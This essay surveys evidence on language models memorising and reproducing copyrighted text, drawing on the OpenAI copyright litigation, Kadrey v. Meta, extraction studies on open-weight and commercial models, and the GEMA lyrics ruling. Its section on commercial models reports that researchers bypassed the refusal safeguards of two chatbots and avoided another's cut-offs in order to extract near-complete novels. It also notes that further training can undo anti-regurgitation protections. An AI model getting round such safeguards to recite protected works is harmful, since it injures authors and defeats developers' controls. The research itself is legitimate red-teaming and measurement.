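The experts searched only for the plaintiffs' works, so they would have missed ChatGPT reciting another author's novel, a song lyric, a software licence or a stranger's email address. The total rate of regurgitation must therefore be higher than the rates in the table, perhaps much higher, but those rates cannot be reliably scaled up. The 212 books include some of the best-selling fiction of recent decades, which is widely quoted online. Most books in a training set are far more obscure, and a model is less likely to have memorised them.

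The searches also found only fairly long matches. Shan's search of the Copilot logs required at least 30 matching words. The ChatGPT searches evidently had a slightly lower threshold, since the longest match in one of them was 29 words. These thresholds are a little looser than the standard extraction test, which requires a match of fifty tokens, or about 37 words, but they still exclude any distinctive sentence of twenty words and a close paraphrase of a whole page.

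The searches may also overcount memorised text, because ChatGPT can copy text it has been given. A user may paste in a page of a novel and ask ChatGPT to correct the spelling, and the corrected page will match the book almost perfectly. ChatGPT can also fetch a news article from the web and quote it. The copying test on OLMo 2 showed that a model can repeat text from its prompt just as well when that text was not in its training data. Unless the experts excluded such cases, some of the 24 news passages may not have come from memorisation.

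The evidence is also becoming dated. The models at issue in the authors' case run from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, and the publishers asked for conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI has released several generations of models since then. The counts are the best available record of what ChatGPT gave its users in its first two years, but they do not measure what chatbots produce now.

### The dispute over the sample

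The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, but accepted 20 million as a first step after OpenAI objected to the cost of preparing more. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose, and to find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

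The publishers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the *Times* sued in December 2023, and that it made tens of billions more unsearchable by compressing them. In May 2025 Ona Wang (2025), the magistrate judge who oversees the evidence, ordered the company in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551* to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for the deletion. According to the publishers, OpenAI kept deleting conversations, and more than a million already chosen for the sample disappeared. OpenAI replaced these with other conversations, and replaced a further 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10% of the sample, but they count the 731,402 as 5% when it is closer to 4%.

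The sample that arrived in December 2025 was hard to use because OpenAI had used an AI tool to black out text in more than 19 billion places, or roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". A version with fewer redactions followed in late January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence, but the publishers say it still concealed names, their web domains and other details they needed for their searches.

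OpenAI has defended its conduct mainly on privacy grounds. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing personal details from 20 million records was technically complicated, and that handing the records over before this was done would greatly increase the risk to users. A month later, in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), it objected that disclosing so many records was far out of proportion to the needs of the case. District judge Sidney Stein rejected that objection in January 2026.

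According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI responded to the request for sanctions in August by accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case". It also pointed to the hundreds of hours and millions of dollars it had spent producing evidence. The legal news service Mealey's reports in *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) that OpenAI considers the alleged violations routine practice in heavily litigated cases.

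Even if the publishers are right about the facts, the substitutions could not easily have changed the count by much. Suppose OpenAI replaced two million conversations, and the true number of news passages was ten times what its expert found. The missing conversations would then have contained 216 cases, a rate of regurgitation about 80 times that of the rest of the sample. There is no obvious reason why deletions and a processing fault would single out such conversations. Even then, the overall rate would be only about one in 83,000 conversations.

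The publishers argue that the substitutions were not random, since they left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up the publishers' articles on the web. This could matter a great deal to their lawsuit, which also covers that practice. It matters much less to the question of memorisation, because ChatGPT can reproduce an article it has just retrieved without having memorised it.

The redactions seem more damaging to the count. News reports contain many names, and blacking out just one in the middle of a sentence is enough to break an exact match. If an expert searched heavily redacted text, the search could have missed many genuine cases, and no simple calculation can put an upper limit on the number. The deletions also left gaps. The publishers say that OpenAI destroyed nearly all the logs from its programming interface, which software companies use to build their own products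 on its models, and said it did not control its business customers' logs. The 20 million conversations come only from the consumer version of ChatGPT.

MediaPost's *News Plaintiffs Dig In* describes a court filing in which the publishers accused OpenAI of adding "blocks and filters" after they sued, specifically to make their works harder to elicit. In its September brief, OpenAI describes the filter as a fail-safe that compares outputs with passages its own tests had identified as especially prone to regurgitation. The two descriptions are compatible. If OpenAI did give the plaintiffs' works special protection, the logs would understate how often ChatGPT regurgitates articles from publishers who never sued. The search of 108 million conversations partly addresses this concern for books, but OpenAI's summary of the news searches includes no comparable check.

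Better evidence may already exist. OpenAI told the court for two years that it had no tool for searching its logs for particular content, and that building one would be slow and expensive. According to the publishers, an OpenAI employee then testified in April 2026 that the company had long had search tools, as well as two collections of 78 million and 10 million conversations with personal details removed. OpenAI had assembled the collections for Project Giraffe, an internal effort on regurgitation, and had the larger one by June 2023. Together they contain 88 million conversations, the same as the number of logs in the March 2026 order. OpenAI evidently used them to evaluate regurgitation, but its findings are redacted in the public version of the motion.

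The court has not settled any of this. Wang put off an earlier request for sanctions in March 2026, and no ruling on the July motion had been reported by early November. Summary judgment was also undecided when Rijo wrote on 2 November. In March, the parties had asked to continue filing briefs until 6 November, which made a decision before the end of the year less likely, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties ask for 3 week extension in OpenAI MDL litigation* (2026). PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) notes that OpenAI cited the disputed count of 24 passages again in a brief of 23 October.

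### Shorter matches in everyday answers

Researchers find more matching text when they count shorter matches and don't limit the search to particular works. In 2024 Michael Aerni and colleagues gave popular chatbots harmless tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial. Up to 15% of the text the chatbots produced consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appear, character for character, on the internet. In the worst cases, the entire answer was online. Careful prompting lowered the average but did not reliably prevent the worst cases.

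The two results don't conflict, even though 15% is more than 100,000 times 0.00012%, partly because Aerni's team counted characters and the experts in New York counted conversations. The team also accepted a match with anything on the internet, and the 50 characters needed for a match are only about nine English words. The polite phrase "please do not hesitate to contact me if you have any" is long enough, and the model could have learned it from many thousands of letters.

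Much of this overlap is therefore not memorisation in the strict sense. To see how much overlap is normal, the researchers compared the chatbots with people on the same tasks. The people produced far less, which makes the result harder to dismiss as ordinary English. However, a chatbot may write more formulaic prose than a person does, so this is not a matched comparison of the kind that Cooper and colleagues use. Answers that match text on the internet from beginning to end are stronger evidence of memorisation, because stock phrases rarely account for a whole answer unless the task has a standard one.

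These chatbots are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. But the study shows how much the results depend on the minimum length of a match. Regurgitation in ordinary use is extremely rare when a match must be at least thirty words long and come from a fixed list of works, whereas overlaps of at least nine words with any text on the internet appeared regularly in ordinary answers.

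### Do only realistic conditions matter?

OpenAI and Microsoft conclude more broadly from the low rates that text researchers obtain by unusual prompting should count for very little. Microsoft calls memorisation "more a hypothetical technical curiosity than a practical reality". Its lawyers point out that the authors' expert already had the books, picked the passages he wanted, and fed the model hundreds of words of surrounding text to get them. OpenAI adds that anyone who wanted to read a novel would find it cheaper and easier to buy a copy than to prompt for it millions of times.

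This is persuasive as an argument about lost sales, because a reader cannot use ChatGPT in place of a novel if it produces thirty words of the book once in a million conversations. The logs are also evidence against the publishers' allegation that ChatGPT extensively regurgitates their articles, even allowing for substantial flaws in the sample.

However, the legal precedent both companies rely on most also took account of text that only a determined user would extract. In 2015 a US appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books and show short snippets of them in search results. The authors who sued had employed people to combine snippets from many searches, which recovered as much as 16% of a book. No ordinary reader would go to that trouble, but the court still considered the figure when it assessed how much text Google had made available. OpenAI uses the 16% as a benchmark and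 argues that the experts in New York recovered far less. The comparison is sensible, but by making it OpenAI concedes that the results of determined effort are relevant.

An average over all conversations can also hide how often people who ask for a text receive it. If a million people use a chatbot and one asks for and receives the opening chapter of a novel, the rate of regurgitation is one in a million, even though everyone who asked for the chapter received it. OpenAI says that people do not use ChatGPT to reproduce old news articles. If so, low demand accounts for part of the low rate, and the rate could rise if people learned that such requests worked. The study of 710 works is more useful here than the log searches because it begins with someone asking about the work.

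The argument is harder to apply to privacy. If a model has memorised a patient's record, the danger comes from someone who sets out to find it, even if the record almost never appears in ordinary use. Deliberate extraction is therefore the realistic test. Security researchers assume a motivated attacker for the same reason.

Microsoft also uses the argument to cast doubt on memorisation itself. It calls the word "something of a misnomer" because, it says, people infer memorisation from a model's outputs instead of observing properties of the model. That is true for outsiders studying a commercial model whose weights are secret, but not for researchers studying open-weight models, who can use probabilistic extraction without generating any text.

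OpenAI's account is closer to the research. Its lawyers accept that a model may encode a passage that appears hundreds of times in the training data, and that nothing in the first stage of training enables it to distinguish a common idiom from a popular copyrighted sentence. They then list the company's measures to stop such passages from reaching users, and cite the low rates in the logs as proof that these measures work. But to the extent that the safeguards explain the low rates, those rates are not evidence that the models have memorised little.

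What counts as realistic use also depends on how a developer distributes its model. OpenAI controls ChatGPT and can change its filters quickly. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters, choose the decoding procedure, and try the same prompt a hundred thousand times without any company logging the results.

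## How much of a particular book do open-weight models hold?

Anyone who has a model's weights can also test how much of a particular book it has memorised, without waiting for a user to ask for that book. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues did this for 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3. That collection of nearly 200,000 titles is part of the Pile, and Meta used it to train its Llama models. Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost from beginning to end.

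The first version of the study, from May 2025, covered 36 books. The team started with *The Great Gatsby*, then added books by authors who were suing Meta and other titles, many of them well known. After noticing that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised several very popular books, they added more bestsellers. This sample can't show how common memorised books are. The latest version, for the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling, helps with this by drawing 100 of its 200 books at random from Books3, though that is still a tiny part of the collection. The team also dropped three small models, changed the number format in which they ran Llama 3.1 (which made little difference), and moved their tests on unseen books from an appendix into the main text.

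### A window moving through the book

The researchers apply probabilistic extraction along the whole length of a book. They take a window of 100 tokens and compute the probability that the model, given the first 50, generates exactly the last 50. Then they move the window a short distance and repeat, which produces tens of thousands of overlapping windows for a single novel.

For every character in the book, they then look up the highest probability of any suffix that includes it. Plotted from the first page to the last, these values form a map on which memorised passages appear as coloured bands. To reduce the map to a single number, the team calculates what they call extraction coverage:

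coverage(t) = characters that lie in at least one suffix with probability t or higher / all characters in the book

The threshold t is a choice, and a lower one counts passages that take more attempts to produce. The lowest threshold the team accepts is 0.1%, and no original passage in the unseen books they tested came close to it.

Coverage is a somewhat generous measure, because a character counts as covered if any one of the many overlapping suffixes that contain it passes. It also doesn't show that a model could recite the book, since every window begins with 50 tokens of the real text.

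### From *Harry Potter* to *Sandman Slim*

The table gives the coverage of two novels in three models, all of which had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | Book | Threshold 1% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
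| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* (first book) | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the lowest threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Harry Potter* rises to about 96%. The model has similarly memorised all of George Orwell's *1984*, though not the editor's foreword in the Books3 edition. Suffixes with a probability of at least 25% cover 54% of the text.

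*Sandman Slim* is much more typical. For most of the 200 books, coverage is below 2% even at the lowest threshold, and in books such as David Henry Hwang's play *M. Butterfly* and Graham Greene's *The Third Man* the team could extract little beyond the copyright notice. Pythia 12B seems to have memorised more of *Sandman Slim* than the far larger Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers take as a sign that larger models do not always memorise more of a given book. But boilerplate may also explain the difference, since Pythia's 0.26% would be 260 words in a 100,000-word novel, about the length of a copyright page.

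Models of similar size can differ greatly in how much of the same book they memorise. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* is about 49%, compared with 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67B model. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether they used Books3 to train those two models. Among Meta's Llama models, later generations have generally memorised more than earlier ones of similar size, and small models have usually memorised less than large ones.

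For books that fall in between, measured coverage depends heavily on the length of the prefix. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is about 12.5% with the standard 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Tests at the standard length can therefore miss most of what a model has memorised of a book.

The other results make it unlikely that such a long prompt simply forces the right continuation. Apart from the copyright notice, coverage of an unseen 2025 novel, Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, stayed at zero at every prefix length. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but no prefix could recover some long stretches of it.

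### Why a low average can hide whole books

The team also ran the usual kind of test on Books3 as a whole. They drew 4,000 books at random, took ten passages from each, and counted every suffix that the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating. They did this three times for each of 13 models. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate, about 0.6%, which a developer could reasonably call rare.

An invented example shows how this fits with the results for *Harry Potter*. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 books of 1,000 passages each, and memorises 95% of each of five famous books and one passage from each of the others.

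| | Number of books | Memorised passages per book | Total memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous books | 5 | 950 | 4,750 |
| Other books | 995 | 1 | 995 |
| Whole collection | 1,000 | 5.7 on average | 5,745 of 1,000,000 (0.57%) |

The average is below 1% although the model has memorised five books almost whole. It would be the same if the model had memorised five or six scattered passages from every book and no book in full, so a novelist cannot tell from the average alone which has happened. A tester who draws 100 of the 1,000 books at random also has a 59% chance of missing all five famous books, and would then report a rate of about 0.1%.

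The real results may follow a similar pattern. *The Alchemist* was one of the hundred books the team drew at random. One book in a hundred with 49% of its passages memorised would by itself add about half a percentage point to the average, which is most of the 0.6%. The comparison is rough, because coverage gives higher figures than a count of passages and one book is very little evidence.

The average limits how many books a model can have memorised whole. If Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some Books3 titles whole and nothing from the rest, a rate of 0.6% would amount to about 1,200 books. The true number is probably well below that, because many of the memorised passages come from books it memorised only in part, but it could be in the hundreds.

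### Generating a book from its first words

High coverage does not show whether a model can produce a book without being prompted with passages from it. The team tested this on *Harry Potter* with about a hundred lines of ordinary code. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it generate 50 tokens at a time, using beam search with eight candidate continuations. The program added each batch to the prompt. Once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens, the program dropped the oldest 50 for every 50 it added, so the opening was soon gone and the model was continuing only its own output.

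The program needed one adjustment because the model tended to produce the end-of-text marker at the ends of chapters. The program replaced this marker with the next chapter number, such as "CHAPTER THREE", which gives the model a hint about its place in the book but none of the prose.

With that change, the model carried on to the end of the book. When the team compared its text with the original word by word, the similarity score was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and the marking of italics, though the model occasionally skipped a single-line paragraph. Errors evidently did not build up, even though each batch depends on the text before it. This may be because the true continuation was so much more probable than any other that small slips made no difference.

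The team describes this as an extreme case, and they could not recover most of the books they tested in this way. But *Memorization*, a 2025 paper by another group, describes reconstructing *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens with Llama 3 70B. *Alice* is out of copyright, so complete copies are easy to find online.

Because Meta gives the weights away, each download of Llama 3.1 70B could count as distributing *Harry Potter* if a court decided that the model contains a copy of the book. Cooper, Lemley and their colleagues put downloads at a million, which they consider conservative. They do not claim that Meta would lose a copyright case, since fair use might protect the model even if it contains the book.

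### The fifty-token finding in *Kadrey v. Meta*

A month after the study first appeared, a federal judge seemed to reach the opposite conclusion about Llama. Thirteen authors, including Coates, Hwang and Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, had sued Meta for training its models on their books. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the United States District Court, N.D. California, ruled for Meta, partly because the models could reproduce so little of those books.

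Experts for both sides had tested this. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make a model regurgitate, and could get no Llama model to produce more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60% of her tests on the Llama model most prone to regurgitation. She also testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. Chhabria concluded that nobody could currently use Llama to "read or otherwise meaningfully access" them. (The ruling describes tokens as words and punctuation marks, but 50 tokens is usually only about 37 words.)

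There is no conflict for most of the plaintiffs' books. Cooper, Lemley and their colleagues also found almost nothing of *Sandman Slim* or *M. Butterfly*, and very little of *This Is How You Lose Her* by Junot Díaz, another plaintiff. *Harry Potter* and *1984* were not part of the case.

The two results also measure different things, since the experts' 50 tokens is the length of a single passage, while coverage adds up passages from all over a book. The study's main test covers at most 50 tokens at a time, so *Harry Potter* would also come out at 50 tokens if judged only by the longest passage the test can recover. The experts may also have stopped at 50 tokens, the standard length for a suffix, in which case they could not have found anything longer.

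The 60% figure is harder to explain because it is far higher than the study's results for most of the same authors would suggest. The expert may have chosen promising passages or allowed many attempts, but this is not clear from Chhabria's summary of the expert's tests. The figure is also a percentage of tests, not of a book's text.

Further training can also affect how much text a model reproduces. Meta had trained its models further to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text, and Chhabria found that this appeared to have worked. The study tested models that continue a text and have not had the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Further training like Meta's can hide memorised text without removing it. *Memorization* confirmed earlier work showing that such protections in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 can be undone, and found that changes to a tiny fraction of the weights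 cause the reversal.

Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* is the real exception. If the expert's testimony about "any significant percentage" was meant to cover Llama 3.1 70B, the study contradicts it for this book. The study is weaker evidence against Chhabria's conclusion about reading, because someone who has to supply up to 800 tokens of a book to get the next 50 must already have the book. Chhabria was asking whether Llama could replace the books in the market, and had to answer from the evidence the two sides submitted. Chhabria stressed in the ruling that it affects only these thirteen authors.

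Cooper, Lemley and their colleagues argue that such differences make class actions a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because each book would need its own test on each model. Even Coates's books differ in how much of them Llama has memorised. The class-action argument helps AI companies, and the ruling lists Lemley among Meta's lawyers. But the measurements support the argument, and the study's finding about *Harry Potter* hardly helps Meta.

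### Why these books and not others?

Repetition in the training data is the most likely explanation. *Memorization* reports that researchers could extract more from popular books, which probably appear more often in the data. The seven largest models that Cooper, Lemley and their colleagues tested, which come from several companies, have all memorised the same two areas of *Beloved*. Both contain famous lines that the team found repeated across the internet.

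Quotations can make it look as if a model was trained on a book when it wasn't. The developers of Phi 4, a Microsoft model, say they did not train it on whole copyrighted books. It could still complete four passages in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Coates was quoting them, and Phi 4 had presumably learned them from other sources.

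Famous quotations can hardly explain how a model memorised a whole novel, because people do not quote every paragraph. Multiple full copies in the training data seem a more likely cause, but the study did not count them and cannot separate their effect from that of excerpts on websites. Meta had downloaded other large book collections besides Books3, so the data could have included several editions of a popular novel.

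A few extra copies of a book may not be enough for a model to memorise it, though. Meta downloaded at least 666 copies of books by the thirteen plaintiffs, an average of about 51 per author, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Yet Llama has memorised little of most of their work. Some of the plaintiffs have written many books, however, and Meta may have removed duplicates before training.

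A model also does not necessarily memorise much of a book just because the book is in its training data. Pythia 12B and Llama 3.1 70B both trained on the Books3 copy of *Harry Potter*, yet at the 1% threshold coverage is 0.4% for Pythia and 91% for Llama. The models differ in size, the rest of their training data and how their developers trained them, so this comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

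The results also do not show what a chatbot would give its users. All 14 models date from 2023 or 2024, and the researchers fed them raw text to continue, with no filter on the output. Most companies that sell access to a chatbot keep its weights secret, so outsiders can study only its replies.

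## How much can be recovered from commercial models?

Testers can recover memorised text from a model's replies alone. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered verbatim training data from ChatGPT, including one string of slightly over 4,000 characters, about a hundredth of the length of a novel. Commercial models are harder to test than open-weight ones because testers can't read their probabilities or use beam search. Developers have also trained these models to hold a conversation, so they don't usually continue a passage when given the first half, and they may refuse to recite a copyrighted book.

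### Asking for a book a few pages at a time

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They ran the tests between mid-August and mid-September 2025 on 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. They chose most of the books because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised large parts of them, so we can't infer from the results how much of a typical book could be extracted.

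The team gave each model the start of a book's first sentence or two, with an instruction to continue the text exactly. They proceeded only if the reply reproduced, in one unbroken run, at least 60% of the words that should have come next. They then repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, output a message that the book had ended, or reached a limit on requests. They supplied none of the book's text apart from the opening.

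Gemini and Grok complied with the plain instruction. Claude and GPT-4.1 did not, so the team bypassed their safeguards before asking them to continue.

The output of such a run can be tens of thousands of words long, and it may follow the book for a chapter, drift away and return. To score it, the researchers calculate what they call near-verbatim recall:

near-verbatim recall = matching words in blocks of at least 100 words / all words in the book

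A program finds runs of words that appear in both texts in the same order. It joins runs separated by no more than two words, then discards any that are still shorter than 20 words. Next, it joins neighbouring runs across gaps of up to ten words and discards any that are still shorter than 100 words. Only the matching words count towards the score, so one passage that spans 150 words of *Frankenstein* adds 141 to the total.

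The minimum is 100 words because the companies don't disclose their training data, so the match itself has to show that the text was in it. Short matches are poor evidence of that, since a model that has learned a novel's plot and characters will produce some of its phrases by chance. Paraphrases are excluded too. GPT-4.1 wrote a scene in which a young lord fights a band of icy creatures in a forest, which closely follows the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, but none of it counts because the wording is different. A hundred words is about 130 to 140 tokens, well over twice the length of the standard suffix.

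The score therefore tends to be too low. It also leaves out passages that the model produces in the wrong order.

The researchers used one unseen book as a control, Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, which came out in July 2025. No model could continue its opening. The comparison is weak, because one book isn't enough to estimate a false-positive rate and they never ran the long second stage on unseen text. But in the tests on open-weight models, output almost never matched unseen prose for even fifty tokens, so it seems very unlikely that luck produced blocks of 100 words, let alone thousands.

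### Four near-complete books and many fragments

For the first *Harry Potter* book, Gemini scored 76.8% and Grok scored 70.3% without any bypassing of safeguards at the first step. With safeguards bypassed, Claude scored 95.8% and GPT-4.1 scored 4.0%. The longest single block, from Gemini, was 9,070 words, or about thirty printed pages.

The table below uses the paper's detailed results, in which the *Harry Potter* scores are slightly lower. A dash means that the paper lists no result.

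| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | – |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter* (first book) | 92.3% | 74.0% | 69.0% | 3.9% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter* (fourth book) | 35.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
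| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | – |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | – |

In 34 of these 45 runs, the team recovered less than 10% of the book. The thirteenth book, Courtney Milan's romance *The Duchess War*, isn't in the table because no model could continue its opening.

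A low percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words. A low score also doesn't show that the model has memorised little. Llama's coverage of *Beloved* rose steeply when testers gave it longer prefixes. In these tests, each model got only the opening of the book and then had to continue from its own output, so once it strayed from the novel, it had no more of the original text to bring it back.

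GPT-4.1's result for *Harry Potter* is low for a different reason. It refused to continue after the first chapter. By then it had written 4,315 words, of which 3,182 (74%) counted as matches. The same calculation gives 80% for Gemini and 79% for Grok over the whole run, so GPT-4.1 was nearly as accurate until it stopped. Later chapters might have gone worse, though, because openings are probably the most widely copied part of any novel. The researchers recovered more text from GPT-4.1 with a more persistent test that supplied the first sentence of every chapter.

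Ahmed and colleagues warn repeatedly against using their results to rank the models. They tuned the settings separately for each model and usually report only the run that recovered the most. They explicitly do not claim that Claude 3.7 Sonnet memorises more than the other three, or that any of the models is better protected.

The tuning matters most for Gemini's *Harry Potter* score. The team tried nine combinations of two settings on that book and kept the one that recovered the most text. The recovered text was still memorised, but a single attempt would probably have recovered less. Gemini's interface also cut off some early runs, which suggests a safeguard against reciting copyrighted material, and the team found a way to avoid the cut-offs. Although the requests to Gemini were plain, an ordinary user would not have worked under quite the same conditions.

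The published cost of the *Harry Potter* run was $119.97 on Claude, $8.16 on Grok, $2.44 on Gemini and $1.37 on GPT-4.1. Claude was expensive largely because each request included the text so far, so the team paid to send it 29 million tokens and received about 118,000 back. The $2.44 for Gemini covers only the reported run, and all the runs on that book together cost $171. The researchers acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a novel.

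The researchers told the four companies about the results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By the end of November Anthropic had stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though this may have been a routine retirement. In December the procedure still worked on some of the systems. None of the companies agreed to an interview for The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026), which contrasted the study's findings with their earlier denials.

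### The forced tests in New York

The experts in the New York lawsuits also tried to extract text from OpenAI's models, but got much less. Most of what is public about their tests comes from OpenAI's own briefs.

In the news cases, OpenAI says its expert picked 19 articles at random, one from each outlet, and submitted more than 9,400 prompts designed to force regurgitation. On average he recovered 2.3% of each article. Experts for the *Times*, the Daily News group and the publisher Ziff Davis used over 250 million prompts, including some on unreleased GPT models and with settings unavailable in ChatGPT. They recovered some text from under 2.6% of those publishers' works and, on average, under 4.4% of the text of each work from which they recovered any.

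For an 800-word article, 4.4% is 35 words, about the length of one standard suffix. But that figure is an average, and the amount recovered may differ widely between articles. OpenAI's 2.3% would be the same if its expert had recovered 44% of one article and nothing from the other 18. The publishers' experts may likewise have recovered long passages from a few articles and only fragments of many others. The taxi investigation in the *Times* complaint shows that some articles can be recovered at length.

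Even a small share of these archives amounts to many articles. The *Times* alone is suing over about six million, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). If the true share is close to 2.6%, the experts got text from more than 150,000 works. The share would be higher if it counted only articles used in training. OpenAI argues that, even by the publishers' own expert evidence, only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works were used. If the same proportion holds for the three publishers' works, the limit for articles in the training data would rise from 2.6% to roughly 4.5%.

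In the authors' lawsuit, OpenAI reports that the plaintiffs' expert submitted more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of them containing passages from the books. The longest unbroken text he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, which OpenAI puts at 0.62% of the novel.

That percentage describes only one passage, and the total could be many times larger. The longest block of the same novel that Ahmed and colleagues recovered from Claude was 1,091 words, or 0.4% of the book, but all the blocks together came to 16,501 words, or 5.6%.

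Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) disputes OpenAI's account. It contends that OpenAI's models encode the word choice, turns of phrase and characters of the plaintiffs' books, and reproduce material from them to users. Much of the public version is blacked out, so it is hard to check OpenAI's summary against the plaintiffs' evidence.

### Why a famous novel comes out and an old article doesn't

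Differences between the models and methods explain part of the gap. The authors' case covers models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini, but none of the four that Ahmed and colleagues tested. The choice of works probably matters more. Ahmed's team picked books that another model was known to have memorised, while OpenAI's expert picked articles at random and the publishers' figures cover their entire archives. Results for 19 novels picked at random from Books3 would probably have been much closer to the news results.

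Repetition is again the most likely reason that more text can be recovered from some works than from others. Reviews, fan sites and study guides keep quoting famous novels, but people soon forget most ordinary news articles and rarely quote them.

Many of the articles are also older than the web. Two-thirds of the *Times* works date from before 1981, PPC Land reports, and the works in dispute include a set of sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. Few websites would have had reason to copy these, unlike an investigation that was widely republished.

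### Song lyrics from simple requests

Lyrics are short, and fans copy them onto many websites, so we should expect models to memorise the popular ones. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in reply to simple queries.

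On 11 November 2025 the Munich court largely agreed with GEMA. It found that the models behind ChatGPT versions 4 and 4o contained the lyrics in a form that could be reproduced, and held that this memorisation was a reproduction under copyright law. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), the court ordered OpenAI to pay damages and to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and its outputs, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The outputs were not always exact, and the only claim the court rejected concerned altered lyrics that ChatGPT had attributed to the songwriters.

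OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). A case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the appeal as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The lower court has meanwhile applied similar reasoning to Suno, an AI music generator. The court held that a model copies a song if people can retrieve the original from it, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

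The plaintiff chose the nine lyrics for its lawsuit, so they can't show how common memorisation is. But they are evidence that a commercial chatbot can reproduce memorised text without elaborate prompting. The appeal court could reject the legal conclusion and still accept that ChatGPT produced the lyrics.

### Can a prompt create the text?

OpenAI mainly objects that all such evidence comes from artificial conditions. In its reply to the *Times* lawsuit, it wrote that "normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way", and in its September brief it said that no ordinary user would even think of the techniques its expert used. Ahmed and colleagues answer that extraction could only have succeeded if the models had memorised the text during training.

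Their answer seems right for the long extractions. A tester can put text into an output only by supplying it in the prompt or by generating many outputs and picking one that happens to match. The prompts for *Harry Potter* contained at most a sentence or two of the book, and Claude's output matched about 76,000 words of it. The method used to get past Claude's safeguards contributed none of the novel's text.

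Picking from many outputs is a more serious worry, since GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 attempts before it continued the opening of *Harry Potter* closely enough. But if a text has probability p on each attempt, then

P(at least one match in n attempts) ≤ n × p

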